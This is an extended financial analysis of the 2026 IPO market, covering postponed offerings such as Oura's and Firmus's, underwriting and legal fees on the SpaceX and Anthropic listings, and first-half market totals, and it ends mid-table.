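Quantinuum and Bending Spoons raised almost exactly the same amount within four weeks of each other. Renaissance Capital called Quantinuum, which develops quantum computers, a "typical SPAC target", but the company chose a traditional IPO over a blank-cheque merger. It raised its price range two days before pricing and sold $1.68 billion of shares, up from a planned $1.4 billion, at a valuation of $15.9 billion. About a month later the shares were 14% below the offer price, and the worst of the year's falls in technology stocks had yet to come.

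Bending Spoons buys established apps and websites and runs them for profit. In March 2026 it had more than 500 million monthly users, 9 million of them paying. Its $4.4 billion of debt was about four times its yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, as adjusted by the company. That implies earnings of roughly $1.1 billion, which puts its $19.5 billion valuation at about 18 times earnings. Investors could judge that multiple against existing earnings, whereas Quantinuum's value depends mostly on sales that quantum computers may generate years from now, and expectations of those sales can change quickly.

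The debt is the main risk at Bending Spoons, especially with interest rates rising, because the company planned to spend the IPO money on more acquisitions. Its chief executive, Luca Ferrari, said it had identified more than 1,000 reasonable targets. The good debut is also weak evidence of how the software companies still waiting to list will do, because few of them have earnings on that scale. Matt Kennedy of Renaissance Capital called it "a data point for the software industry" but added that Bending Spoons had "a very different profile" from most of them.

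## Withdrawing an offering: Oura, Firmus and the autumn of 2026

Cerebras had raised its price range in May because investors wanted more shares than it was selling. By September, several companies were facing too little demand for their shares. The smart-ring maker Oura postponed its IPO on 29 September, the day it was due to set its offer price. Ten days later, the data-centre operator Firmus dropped what would have been Australia's second-largest new share sale.

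### Cutting, shrinking, postponing or withdrawing

A company that can't sell its shares on the planned terms can cut the price, which usually allows the offering to go ahead. Liftoff Mobile did this in June, listing at a valuation 22% below the one it first sought. As in the Databricks example, the cost falls mostly on existing owners who want to sell.

Selling fewer shares protects the price but raises less money. It also leaves fewer shares to trade, so a few large orders can move the price a long way.

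A company that postpones can leave its registration statement on file and come back when the market improves. But it has already paid most of its lawyers' and accountants' bills, and the market may get worse. Huxiu's *AI公司的IPO，开始集体踩刹车了* (2026) describes two companies from the spring of 2000. The search engine AltaVista postponed a $280 million IPO and never listed, while the fibre-network builder 360networks cut its offering from $860 million to about $600 million and completed it.

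A company that withdraws has to file a new registration statement if it later decides to go public. But it can stop updating the old one and concentrate on raising private money, as Motive did in September.

Outsiders often get some warning before a company withdraws an offering. The company may lower its price range, or narrow it towards the bottom. If a range of $20 to $22 becomes $20 to $20.50, few investors were probably willing to pay $22. The company may also offer fewer shares, as the space-systems developer Gravitics did in October when it cut its offering by 60%, according to Chittum. If the pricing slips by a day or more, the banks are probably still looking for buyers. The hardest sign to spot is a roadshow that doesn't start when expected, since the company doesn't have to announce the delay.

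### Five times the orders and still no deal

Investors reportedly ordered four or five times as many Oura shares as were on offer. An offering can still fail with that much demand, because that ratio doesn't reflect the prices investors offered.

Harrowmere, another invented company, wants to sell 10 million shares at $20 to $22. Investors order 50 million, so a banker can truthfully tell a journalist that the offering is five times oversubscribed. But every investor has ordered four times as many shares as it wants.

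| Highest price these investors will pay | Shares ordered | Total ordered at this price or above | Total really wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $22 | 6 million | 6 million | 1.5 million |
| $20 | 14 million | 20 million | 5 million |
| $18 | 24 million | 44 million | 11 million |
| $16 | 6 million | 50 million | 12.5 million |

At $22, investors haven't ordered enough shares to cover the offering. At $20, they have ordered twice the shares available but actually want only 5 million. If the banks sold all 10 million at $20, the buyers would have twice what they wanted and would start selling the surplus on the first day. The next group of buyers will pay only $18, so the price would fall towards $18, a 10% loss for everyone who bought in the IPO.

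The most that Harrowmere can sell to investors who want to keep the shares depends on the price:

| Choice | Shares sold | Price | Proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan, at the midpoint | 10 million | $21 | $210 million |
| Cut the price | 10 million | $18 | $180 million |
| Sell fewer shares | 5 million | $20 | $100 million |
| Postpone or withdraw | None | None | None |

Cutting the price costs Harrowmere $30 million and looks like the obvious choice, though less so to an early investor who had planned to sell a large stake at $21, or to a chief executive who has told employees what their shares would be worth.

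The bankers have to guess the last column of the order table from what they know of each investor, which is one reason a deal can look healthy until a few hours before pricing.

### What Oura was asking for

Oura's ring tracks sleep, activity and heart health, and a paid subscription provides fuller analysis of the readings. The company filed publicly on 3 September. That day, Patnaik (2026), in *Smart Ring Maker Oura Files for US IPO as Revenue Surges*, reported for Bloomberg that the listing could raise as much as $3 billion, and Renaissance Capital's *Oura Farming* (2026) estimated more than $2.5 billion. Oura then planned to sell 50 million shares at $40 to $44 each, which would raise $2.0 billion to $2.2 billion. The lower target was at most a faint sign of weak demand, because the higher figures were only estimates.

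At $44 a share, Oura's valuation would have been about $14.1 billion based on issued shares alone and $15.6 billion on a "fully diluted" count, which adds shares the company has promised but not yet issued.

Oura's revenue for the twelve months to June 2026 was $1.4 billion, according to Renaissance Capital. Some reports give the twelve-month figure as $1.21 billion, which was Oura's revenue for only nine months to June. Using the correct figure lowers that valuation from 13 times revenue to 11.

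The Next Web's *Oura’s $924m loss is the price of buying back its own shares* (2026) explains why some outlets called Oura profitable while others reported a $924.3 million loss. Oura had a net income of $60.8 million over the nine months, but it bought back preferred shares from early investors for $985.0 million more than their value in its accounts. Accounting rules deduct that premium from the profit that belongs to ordinary shareholders, so the $924.3 million loss came from the buyback, not from operations. The latest quarter was more concerning, because Oura lost $10.0 million after a large rise in marketing and research spending.

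Whether 11 times revenue was too much depends on whether Oura is more like a software company or a device maker. Its paid members had doubled in a year to 5.0 million, and it kept 89% of membership revenue after direct costs, which is typical of a software company. But rings still brought in 80% of revenue. *Why Oura really pulled its IPO* (Chittum, 2026) quotes Kat Siu of IPOX, which runs indexes of newly listed companies, as saying that investors could justify the valuation for a digital-health platform, but that it was "pretty hefty" for a ring manufacturer. Gil Luria of the investment bank D.A. Davidson compared Oura with two earlier gadget makers, the exercise-bike company Peloton and the camera maker GoPro. Peloton had lost over 82% since its 2019 IPO, and GoPro over 94% since 2014.

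### The morning of 29 September

Oura postponed its IPO hours before it was due to price. The price range was still $40 to $44, so investors who watched only the prospectus had little warning. The company blamed uncertainty in the IPO market and said it was delaying "despite strong demand".

A source for Primack (2026), in *Smart-ring maker Oura delays $2 billion IPO*, instead emphasized that Oura could not get the price it wanted, partly because bond yields and oil prices were moving sharply. The source put orders at about five times the shares on offer, but that did not mean investors would pay the top of the range. Huxiu, citing Reuters, gives about four times. Both figures may describe the same demand, since some people count only the orders beyond the shares on offer.

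The choice of sellers probably made a price cut harder to accept. Oura itself was selling only 13.5 million of the 50 million shares, and existing holders were selling the other 36.5 million. Suppose the banks had proposed $36, which is $6 below the midpoint:

Existing holders: 36.5 million × $6 = $219 million less

Oura: 13.5 million × $6 = $81 million less

Oura could have made up its own shortfall by issuing another 2.25 million shares, about 0.7% of the company. The selling holders' only remedy was to keep their shares.

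Oura could also have gone ahead without them. Selling just its own 13.5 million shares would have raised $567 million at the midpoint of the price range, but the public would then have held only about 4% of the company.

Both prices would have valued Oura above the $11 billion set by its last private investors in the autumn of 2025. On the fully diluted count, an IPO price of about $31 would have matched that valuation. Some holders had accepted much less. Bloomberg Law's *Smart Ring Maker Oura Said to Plan Tender Offer at 25% Discount* (2026) described a planned sale at roughly a quarter below the $11 billion round, which implies about $8.3 billion. Oura completed a $534 million tender offer in February. Seven months later, it sought an IPO valuation up to 89% above that implied figure. Revenue had grown quickly in between, and shares that are hard to resell usually trade at a discount,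 but a fund manager could reasonably have wondered why the increase was so large.

Tom Hale, Oura's chief executive, said the company had "the luxury of choosing our moment". That is partly true. The February tender had already let some investors cash out, and Oura was profitable over the nine months as a whole. But it had spent $1.17 billion on its own shares in that time, partly with borrowed money, and at the end of June it held $371.8 million in cash and owed $375 million on its credit line. Oura could afford to wait, but less easily than a company such as Databricks.

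### Firmus and the energy companies

Companies other than Oura also postponed or dropped offerings. The table lists five such cases within about a month, three of them in the United States.

| Company | Business | Market | Amount sought | Last known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtec | Nuclear equipment and power | US (Nasdaq) | $750m to $900m | Postponed in mid-September, withdrawn on 25 September |
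| SB Energy | SoftBank's energy business | US | No figure | Put off by 21 September |
| Oura | Smart rings | US (Nasdaq) | $2.0bn to $2.2bn | Postponed on 29 September |
| Firmus | AI data centres | Australia | $5bn | Dropped on 9 October, seeking private money |
| AirTrunk's property trust | Data centres | Singapore | About $1.5bn | Reportedly paused on 13 October |

The evidence for these entries varies. Oura's SEC filing and announcement establish its postponement. *Holtec Postponed Its IPO* (Moltzen, 2026) gives the terms of the offering as 50 million shares at $15 to $18, and Nuclear Engineering International's *Holtec suspends IPO plans* (2026) confirms that it was a US offering. *AI-related IPOs postponed as investors grow cautious* (Goswami, 2026) cites a New York Times report for SB Energy's delay. The US label comes from a Financial Times list relayed by Ecorazzi's *Wall Street’s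 IPO Market Loses Momentum as Investors Become More Selective* (2026). Huxiu is the only source for AirTrunk's pause, so that entry needs the most caution.

Firmus set the most ambitious price. *Australian Nvidia-backed AI data centre operator Firmus scraps $5 billion IPO* (Murdoch and Chen, 2026) reports that the company planned to sell shares at A$11 each, valuing it at $30.6 billion. Private investors had valued it at $10.5 billion at the start of August. According to Huxiu, Firmus was valued at A$1.85 billion in September 2025 and sought A$44 billion in the IPO, so its valuation would have risen almost 24-fold in a year.

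Firmus had only two data centres online, in Melbourne and Singapore, with a combined capacity of 42 megawatts, about 4% of the 1,000 it planned. As a rough comparison, Blackstone, a private equity firm, paid more than A$24 billion for AirTrunk in 2024, including its debt. Customers have committed to more than 800 megawatts of AirTrunk's capacity, which puts the price at about A$30 million per committed megawatt. Firmus's price was A$44 million per planned megawatt, excluding the debt it would need to build that capacity.

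Unlike Oura, Firmus gave outsiders several days of warning before withdrawing its offering. The Bull's *Firmus IPO Officially Shelved* (2026) describes a week of "toing and froing" before institutions rejected the price. Firmus had considered cutting the price to A$8.25, according to Huxiu, but still did not find enough buyers. Even at that price, the company's valuation would have been more than twice what it was in August. Its board said the terms did not reflect the strength of the business, and Firmus turned to private investors.

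In a Financial Times interview excerpted in nuclear-news' *Huge nuclear energy initial public offering put on hold amid economic concerns* (2026), Holtec's founder, Kris Singh, said the company's IPO was on hold because the market had turned sharply against AI data centres in the previous few weeks. Holtec does not run data centres, but Singh said investors saw it, "rightly or wrongly", as a future supplier of the centres' electricity.

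Four days after the postponement, Holtec also disclosed that a fuel assembly had tilted and become stuck during loading at its Palisades reactor, which paused the work. The timing is not evidence that the incident caused the delay, though it invites suspicion. Other companies with data-centre links were struggling in the same weeks without a similar incident.

### Who moved, the sellers or the buyers

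Ritter thinks the real problem for companies that pulled their IPOs in the autumn of 2026 was that sellers wanted too much. "It's a question of price," he said in October. He told Chittum that companies that pull their IPOs "always blame it on market conditions."

He is right that the companies' own statements are weak evidence, since a company would blame the market whether it had overpriced its offering or been hit by a bad market. But his explanation that "they asked too much" is in a sense always true, because nearly every failed offering would have found buyers at a low enough price. The explanation is more informative if the sellers had raised their demands than if buyers had lowered their offers.

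Firmus's sellers had clearly raised their asking price. It tripled between early August and October, but nothing in the company's reported operations did, so investors could have refused the price without turning against AI.

The common account of a gap between private and public prices fits Oura better than Firmus. Oura's prospectus figures imply revenue of about $0.9 billion in the year to September 2025, so its $11 billion private valuation was about 12 times revenue. At the top of the range, the IPO price was 11 times revenue. Oura was asking public investors for about the same multiple that private investors had paid, while Firmus was asking for far more than its private investors had just paid.

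The spring rally may have encouraged both companies. Renaissance Capital's fund of newly listed shares gained 42% in the second quarter, according to Huxiu, and sellers who had come to expect those prices would have found it hard to accept September's lower ones.

The Federal Reserve also raised its main interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point on 16 September, to between 3.75% and 4%. A rise that small only slightly reduces the present value of distant profits. If investors want a 9% yearly return, $100 of profit ten years away is worth $42.24 today. At 9.25% it is worth $41.28, or 2.3% less. If the required return rises by a full point, to 10%, the value falls by 8.7%. The September rise alone therefore could not account for a cut as large as the 25% that Firmus considered. AP's *Smart ring maker Oura puts off initial public offering* (2026) lists a broader surge in bond yields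 among the causes of the slowdown, and that surge mattered more.

The dates also make it less likely that the September rate rise caused Oura's offering to fail. Huxiu reports that Oura's roadshow began on 21 September, five days after the rise, so the banks knew about it when they set the price range. Yields kept moving during the roadshow, which could have hurt the offering, but biotech companies were still listing in October at the same interest rates.

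Rates mattered more for companies that planned to borrow heavily. Lochlan Holloway of Morningstar estimated that Firmus's debt could reach $30 billion once it had built all its data centres, about six times its forecast operating earnings for 2028. On those figures, each extra percentage point of interest would eventually cost $300 million a year, or 6% of those earnings. Debt doesn't explain Oura's withdrawal, though, or Bamboo Insurance's postponement, which Chittum also reports.

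A general fall in share prices doesn't explain the September postponements either. When Chittum wrote in early October, the S&P 500 was up more than 13% for the year and less than 1% below its record. Luria called the market "remarkably stable" and thought Oura's explanation "a little bit of a stretch". The decline had been narrower, among AI-related shares. Goswami found that the most direct AI investments were holding up while smaller deals further down the chain struggled. In the week that SB Energy's delay was reported, SoftBank was attracting healthy demand for bonds to fund its OpenAI investment. The technology sell-off of early November came too late to have caused any of the five postponements.

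The evidence suggests that the causes differed by company. An ambitious price explains most of what happened at Firmus and probably at Oura. Doubts about data centres better explain what happened at Holtec and SB Energy, since Holtec supplied the industry and its founder cited those doubts himself. If AirTrunk did pause, that would support the same explanation, because it was a far more mature business than Firmus. Rising yields made all five offerings harder to sell.

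The episode was also much smaller than the one Huxiu compares it with. In the second quarter of 2000, companies withdrew or delayed 85 US IPOs, up from 20 in the first, and 32 companies cut their price ranges. Those withdrawals followed a collapse in technology shares, whereas most of those in 2026 came when the main index was near its peak.

### Which offerings had resumed by December

It is unclear whether any of the five had resumed its offering by early December. Oura gave no new date when it postponed. Holtec would need to file again because it had withdrawn, and Huxiu reported that AirTrunk's trust might wait until 2027.

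Oura must publish audited results for the year to September before it can sell shares, so a return should be visible in advance. Telecompaper's *Oura postpones share offering amid IPO market uncertainty* (2026) reports that the company's registration statement had not taken effect when it postponed. The June accounts in that statement became too old to use in mid-November. Oura had forecast revenue growth of 90% for the year to September, which would mean revenue of roughly $1.7 billion. If it met the forecast, the $15.6 billion valuation would be about nine times revenue, and Oura could better justify asking for the same price.

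## What banks and lawyers stood to earn, and what they earned

In January, the Financial Times reported hopes of a windfall for banks, lawyers and investors, and the New York Times put the banks' possible fees in the hundreds of millions of dollars. In February, Bloomberg wrote that SpaceX's banks would reap "astronomical fees". When Oura postponed its IPO in September, its banks lost their fee, because underwriters take their pay from the proceeds of the share sale.

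In March, Fortune (2026) gave a more exact estimate, assuming that SpaceX would raise about $50 billion and that three lead banks would each earn up to $120 million. SpaceX raised $75 billion, 50% more than Fortune had assumed, but Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley earned only about $100 million each, so SpaceX must have bargained hard.

### Why the percentage falls as the deal grows

In the Pellbrook example, a gross spread of 7% on the $200 million offering gives the banks $14 million, or $1.40 a share, and leaves the seller $18.60 a share. Each seller pays the fee on the shares it sells, so if early investors had sold 4 million of the 10 million shares, they would have paid $5.6 million of the fee.

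Seven per cent is the usual underwriting spread for an American offering of this size. In *The Seven Percent Solution* (2000), Hsuan-Chi Chen and Jay Ritter found that more than 90% of recent US IPOs raising $20 million to $80 million had a spread of exactly 7%. Mark Abrahamson, Tim Jenkinson and Howard Jones reported in 2011 that 7% had become the norm for offerings of up to $250 million. BitGo also paid exactly 7%.

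The table compares four 2026 offerings. The fees for BitGo and Cerebras come from their prospectuses, and those for Anthropic and SpaceX come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic and SpaceX IPOs Generate About $1.05 Billion in Fees* (2026). The figures exclude fees on any extra shares that the underwriters had an option to buy.

| Company | Proceeds | Gross spread | Fee | Banks | Average per bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
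| BitGo | $212.8m | 7.00% | $14.9m | 14 | $1.1m |
| Cerebras | $5.55bn | 2.35% | $130.4m | 14 | $9.3m |
| SpaceX | $75.0bn | 0.67% | $500m | 23 | $21.7m |
| Anthropic | $81.3bn | 0.68% | $550m | 22 | $25.0m |

The percentage falls partly because the work grows more slowly than the amount raised. Cerebras raised 26 times as much as BitGo, but its banks did not need 26 times as many meetings, since a large fund can place a larger order. The risk doesn't grow in proportion either, because the banks sign the underwriting agreement only after they have collected the orders.

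SpaceX also had bargaining power over fees, because every large bank wanted a place on the biggest IPO in history and the company could choose banks that accepted its terms. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported in early June that SpaceX was negotiating to pay less than 0.75%. It ended up paying 0.67%, which saved it about $62 million compared with 0.75%. At BitGo's rate, it would have paid $5.25 billion.

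Economists disagree about why so many smaller companies pay the same 7% fee. Chen and Ritter thought that banks avoided competing on price. Robert Hansen argued in 2001 that 7% could be an efficient standard contract, with banks competing on reputation and service. But Abrahamson and colleagues found that European companies paid about three percentage points less, often to the same banks. That counts against Hansen's explanation, although a greater risk of lawsuits in America might account for some of the gap.

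### How the banks divide the fee

In the traditional textbook split, 20% of the spread pays for managing the offering, 20% for underwriting it and 60% for selling the shares. Pellbrook's $14 million would divide into $2.8 million, $2.8 million and $8.4 million. The lead banks keep most of the management fee and usually sell the most shares, so they earn far more than the average in the table.

Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley led Anthropic's offering, each underwriting 20.5% of the shares and earning $113 million (Chittum, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO nets Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley $113 million apiece*). If the banks split the fee in proportion to the shares they underwrote, JPMorgan and Citigroup, with 10% each, received about $55 million apiece, and Bank of America, with 3%, received about $16.5 million. That leaves about $198 million for the other 17 banks, an average of less than $12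 million each.

Fees also don't reflect every difference between lead banks. Goldman and Morgan Stanley earned about the same from SpaceX, but Goldman was the "lead left" bank, named at the top left of the prospectus cover. Ritter told Fortune (2026) that this bank largely decides which funds and other institutions receive shares. The other top banks get an outsized part of the fee but have little say in this.

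### The extra shares

Banks can also earn money from the over-allotment option. They usually sell the extra shares at the outset, before they own them. If the stock rises, they buy those shares from the company at the offer price, less their fee. If it falls, they can buy the shares in the market instead.

Suppose Pellbrook's banks sell 1.5 million extra shares at $20. If the stock rises to $25, they buy those shares from Pellbrook at $18.60 and keep $1.40 on each, or $2.1 million. If the stock falls to $18, they can buy them in the market and keep $2 on each, or $3 million. So the banks can make more on the extra shares when the stock falls, though their own buying tends to push the price up and reduce the profit.

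BitGo's option covered 1.77 million shares and would have brought its banks $2.2 million in fees. If the banks had sold all the extra shares at $18 and bought them back at $14.50, where the stock stood two days after pricing, they would have made $6.2 million. Cerebras's stock rose, and Cerebras (2026) announced that its underwriters had used their option in full. At the standard fee per share, that added about $19.6 million to their fees, for a total of $150 million.

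SpaceX and Anthropic did not pay this extra fee. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Strikes Rare Deal to Pay $0 to Bankers for IPO Greenshoe* (2026) estimated that the banks missed out on $75 million because SpaceX paid no commission on the option shares. Anthropic's prospectus has the same term. At the rate Anthropic paid on the basic offering, the option shares would have earned its banks about $82 million more. SpaceX and Anthropic paid 0.58% and 0.59% of their proceeds, including those from the option shares.

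Anthropic's IPO fell about $200,000 short of a fee record. Chittum wrote on the first day of trading that the deal could overtake Visa's 2008 IPO, which paid $550.2 million in fees, if the underwriters used their option to buy more shares. They had used all of it by the time Anthropic (2026) announced the closing the next day, but the option shares carried no fee, so the total stayed at $549,995,600.

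SpaceX's accounts don't show exactly how much it paid its banks. Its later quarterly report gives a combined $575 million for underwriting commissions and other offering costs, $75 million more than the $500 million underwriting fee. Legal costs account for $25.5 million of the difference. The rest probably went on accounting, registration and similar costs, though it could include a discretionary payment to the banks, since Advisor Perspectives had described the $500 million as a base fee. The prospectus rules out a commission on the option shares, although the fee SpaceX avoided on them also equals $75 million.

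### Trading, loans and new millionaires

The banks' largest possible gain, and the hardest to measure, is the trading business that investors may give them in return for cheap IPO shares. Ritter told Fortune in March that favoured clients typically return about 30% of their first-day gain this way. SpaceX's buyers had a paper gain of about $14 billion on the first day, and institutions received roughly 80% of the shares. Thirty per cent of the institutions' gain would be about $3.4 billion, almost seven times the official fee.

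I doubt the banks collected that much. A fund has reason to reward a bank for a scarce allocation, but SpaceX had $75 billion of shares to sell and could hardly have left out the largest funds. Many buyers had also lost most of their gain by the end of August. Banks don't report this income separately, so it would be included in their ordinary trading revenue.

EconoTimes puts the combined equities revenue of Goldman, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan at $51.89 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Together, the three had earned about $1 billion from US IPOs before Anthropic's, about 2% as much. A slightly busier year for trading would therefore have earned them more than both giant IPOs.

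Banks also lend to companies that are about to list. In August, a Bloomberg report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said that Anthropic was about to arrange a credit line of more than $10 billion before its public filing. Lenders usually charge a small yearly fee on money the company has not borrowed. If the fee were 0.1%, an unused $10 billion line would earn all the lenders together only $10 million a year. But Anthropic could still add banks to its IPO at the time, so a bank that wanted a place had a good reason to lend cheaply.

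Managing employees' new wealth offers banks a steadier income. If an employee sells $5 million of shares and pays a bank 0.8% a year to manage the money, the bank earns $40,000 a year. At that assumed rate, Goldman would need about 2,800 such clients to earn as much each year as it did from Anthropic's IPO. Most employees can't sell until their lock-ups end, so little of this income would have reached the banks by December. Morgan Stanley could also find clients through the SpaceX offering, because its online broker, E*Trade, helped distribute the shares.

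### What the lawyers charged

A company usually discloses its legal costs in Part II of the registration statement, after the prospectus. A table there, titled "Other Expenses of Issuance and Distribution", lists the company's estimates for lawyers, accountants, printing and registration. Early versions often leave fees blank, so the last amendment is the best place to look. For example, the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, had no figures for the underwriters' discount.

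LawFuel's *SpaceX's $75 Billion Liftoff* compares three large offerings, including Medline's in 2025.

| Company | Proceeds | Legal costs | Per $1,000 raised | Company's main law firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medline | $6.3bn | $25.2m | $4.00 | Simpson Thacher & Bartlett |
| Cerebras | $5.55bn | $4.1m | $0.74 | Latham & Watkins |
| SpaceX | $75.0bn | $25.5m | $0.34 | Gibson, Dunn & Crutcher |

Medline and Cerebras raised similar amounts, but Medline's legal bill was six times as large. SpaceX raised about 12 times as much as Medline and had almost the same legal bill. Lawyers mostly charge for their time, so the bill depends on how complicated the company and the offering are. Medline had several private equity owners, whose interests and agreements probably created more work for its lawyers. Cerebras had already drafted a prospectus for its failed attempt in 2024, and its $4.1 million legal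 bill may not include all of that work.

SpaceX's offering was also complicated because it had to follow many countries' rules, and each set of rules adds work however much money investors in that country put in. SpaceX's lawyer Harrison Tucker told Barbarino (2026), in *How Gibson Dunn Helped SpaceX Pull Off Its $75B Global IPO*, that it was the first IPO with registered offerings to individual investors in 11 jurisdictions. Davis Polk's *SpaceX $75 billion IPO* lists ten countries where the company used local prospectuses, from Australia to Switzerland, as well as separate arrangements in Japan and the United Kingdom.

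Bloomberg Law's *Gibson Dunn SpaceX IPO Team Went Round the World With 60 Lawyers* (2026) describes daily calls at 8 a.m., sometimes seven days a week, and several lawyers who worked on nothing else for months. At an assumed $1,500 an hour, the $25.5 million in legal fees would cover 17,000 hours, or about seven full-time weeks for each of the 60 lawyers. But SpaceX did not say how much each law firm received, according to Bar & Bench's *$25.5 million in legal fees*.

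The company's figure normally excludes the fees of the underwriters' lawyers, which the banks pay out of their own fee. Davis Polk represented the underwriters in both the SpaceX and Cerebras deals, so its income from them is probably missing from the table.

Gibson Dunn takes in more than $3 billion a year, so even the whole $25.5 million would be less than 1% of its annual revenue. The relationship with SpaceX is probably worth more. Gibson Dunn also advised the company on its merger with xAI, its $17 billion purchase of wireless spectrum and its agreement to pay up to $60 billion for the AI company Cursor. According to Bloomberg Law, the firm was the top legal adviser to companies going public in the first half of 2026.

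Wilson Sonsini advised Anthropic on its listing, and Bar & Bench's *Which law firms are advising on Anthropic's IPO?* (2026) also names Freshfields, Cravath, Orrick and Cleary Gottlieb. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic IPOs Drive Work to Big Law Practices* (2026) found that firms were also preparing listings in energy, insurance, mining and health care. Vinson & Elkins and Latham both worked on the May IPOs of the geothermal company Fervo Energy and the landowner EagleRock, which raised $320 million. Skadden lawyers also reported more bond work as companies borrowed to pay for AI and infrastructure.

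The same article quotes Ian Schuman of Latham, who expected companies to bring their listings forward. He has a commercial interest in saying so, and he turned out to be wrong about several technology companies that autumn. Ryan Dzierniejko of Skadden was more careful, warning that a disappointing listing by one of the giants could make other companies cautious. Lawyers could expect to charge for the preparation in either case. OpenAI had hired Cooley and Wachtell for an IPO that it then put off until 2027, and it presumably paid both firms for their work in the meantime.

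### Who pays for a withdrawn offering

The underwriters lose the most income when a company withdraws its offering. At Cerebras's fee rate of 2.35%, they would have earned about $49 million on Oura's planned $2.1 billion offering. Oura's rate would probably have been higher, since its offering was less than half the size of Cerebras's and smaller offerings usually carry higher rates.

A price cut would have cost the banks much less. At $36 a share, the same percentage would have earned them $42 million, $7 million below the original fee, while Oura's existing holders would have received $219 million less for their shares. A bank that recommends a lower price may be giving good advice, but it also has a strong financial reason to want the sale to go ahead.

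The banks normally pay their own staff and lawyers, although some agreements require the company to reimburse certain expenses. The company pays its own lawyers, accountants and printers. It usually also covers registration costs for selling shareholders, who pay only the underwriters' fee on the shares they sell. If Oura had agreed to these usual terms, it would have paid nearly all the costs other than the underwriters' fee, even though existing holders were offering 73% of the shares.

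Accounting rules delay the effect on reported profit, even though the money is spent whether or not the IPO goes ahead. A company can defer the direct costs of an offering and later deduct them from the proceeds, but it must expense them if it abandons the offering. SEC staff treat a postponement of more than 90 days as abandonment, which would give Oura until 28 December.

### How much came from the giants

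EconoTimes, citing Reuters, reports that Goldman, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan had each earned more than $330 million from US IPOs in 2026 before Anthropic's offering, compared with about $260 million each in 2025. The table adds the Anthropic fees to the 2026 totals, then subtracts the fees from both SpaceX and Anthropic. JPMorgan's share of the SpaceX fee is an assumption based on the 10% of Anthropic's offering that it underwrote.

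| US IPO fees | Goldman Sachs | Morgan Stanley | JPMorgan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | About $260m | About $260m | About $260m |
| 2026 before Anthropic | Over $330m | Over $330m | Over $330m |
| Anthropic | $113m | $113m | About $55m |
| 2026 including Anthropic | Over $443m | Over $443m | Over $385m |
| SpaceX, included above | About $100m | About $100m | $50m (assumed) |
| 2026 without the two giants | Over $230m | Over $230m | Over $280m |

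Goldman's and Morgan Stanley's IPO fees rose by at least 70%, and almost half of their 2026 total came from SpaceX and Anthropic. The 2026 figures leave out the last six weeks of the year. Allowing for that, the two banks' fees from other companies ran at about the same rate as in 2025, so on these rough numbers SpaceX and Anthropic accounted for nearly all of the increase. JPMorgan may have earned slightly more from the rest of the market than it did in 2025, but that depends on its assumed share of the SpaceX fees.

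Even that comparison could overstate what the banks earned from ordinary deals, because the remainder may include any fees they earned from SK hynix's $26.5 billion offering. Matt Kennedy of Renaissance Capital told Chittum that the number of deals had disappointed many people and that giant IPOs had done "a lot of the heavy lifting" for the banks.

The two giants paid banks $1.05 billion in fees, as much as 75 offerings of Pellbrook's size would have paid. Only 71 US IPOs raised $100 million or more in all of 2025. But the 75 Pellbrook-sized offerings would have raised $15 billion in total, less than a tenth of what the giants raised, so total proceeds are a poor guide to what banks earn.

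Underwriters as a group probably gained from SpaceX's IPO even if it crowded out other companies. Twenty IPOs, the top of Haslett's estimate, would have paid them about $305 million at the average 2025 deal size and a 7% spread, well below the $500 million from SpaceX.

The losses would have fallen on different banks, though. Craig-Hallum, Rosenblatt and Wedbush, three smaller firms, underwrote both the BitGo and Cerebras offerings, and such firms depend more on mid-sized deals. If a small bank had no part in SpaceX's offering and missed ten deals like BitGo's, it would have lost about $11 million, assuming an average share of each fee.

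## Whether 2026 was the big year that was forecast

SpaceX, Anthropic and the South Korean chipmaker SK hynix together raised $182.8 billion from US investors in 2026, about 80% of the money raised in US IPOs up to the day Anthropic priced its IPO. Whether a January forecast came true therefore depends partly on how you count these three companies, and partly on whether the forecast was about money, the number of IPOs or the range of industries.

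### The first half: what the $137 billion includes

The SEC (2026) counted 208 IPOs raising over $137 billion in the first half of the year, up from 180 raising over $27 billion a year earlier. If the SEC recorded SpaceX's IPO at $75 billion, the others raised about $62 billion. S&P Global (2026) recorded SpaceX's at $86.2 billion, which includes the extra shares the underwriters bought.

The SEC's release does not give its figure for SpaceX, but the SEC almost certainly used $75 billion rather than $86.2 billion. According to the SEC's *Initial Public Offerings (IPOs)*, its totals include blank-cheque companies (SPACs) and funds. CFO Dive (2026) cites PwC's count of 118 SPAC IPOs in the half, which raised about $21 billion. Excluding those SPACs, the SEC's total falls to about $116 billion from 90 IPOs. Renaissance Capital, which leaves SPACs out and counts SpaceX at $75 billion, has a total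 of $114.7 billion. If the SEC had used $86.2 billion, the other operating companies in its count would have raised only about $30 billion, roughly $10 billion less than in Renaissance Capital's narrower count.

| First half of 2026 | IPOs | Proceeds | SPACs | SpaceX counted at | Without SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | 208 | Over $137bn | Included | $75bn (inferred) | About $62bn |
| S&P Global | 192 | $153.3bn | Included | $86.2bn | $67.1bn |
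| Renaissance Capital | 82 | $114.7bn | Excluded | $75bn | $39.7bn |

The $62 billion is therefore correct, but a third of it went to shell companies with no business. Operating companies other than SpaceX raised about $40 billion, still around two and a half times what operating companies raised in the first half of 2025.

SPACs also account for all of the 16% rise in the SEC's count of IPOs. SPAC IPOs rose from 66 to 118, while other IPOs fell from 114 to 90. In *Bold Blank Checks*, Pusey (2026) had already pointed to the SPACs in July, when the SEC had published only its first-quarter figures. PLI's *SEC Publishes Updated Market Statistics* (2026) gives those figures as 99 IPOs raising over $22 billion, which leaves 109 IPOs and about $115 billion for the second quarter.

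### A strong spring and a weak summer

Renaissance Capital's figures are better for following the year because they exclude SPACs and the firm made one of the main forecasts. The first two rows below come from its *US IPO Market 1Q 2026 Quarterly Review* (2026) and *US IPO Market 2Q 2026 Quarterly Review* (2026), with a small July revision. The latest total, 114 IPOs raising $147.6 billion by mid-October, comes from Patel's *Upcoming and Recent IPOs in 2026* (2026), which cites Renaissance Capital. The third row is the difference between that total and the earlier figures.

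| 2026 | IPOs | Proceeds | Proceeds without SpaceX and SK hynix | 2025 |
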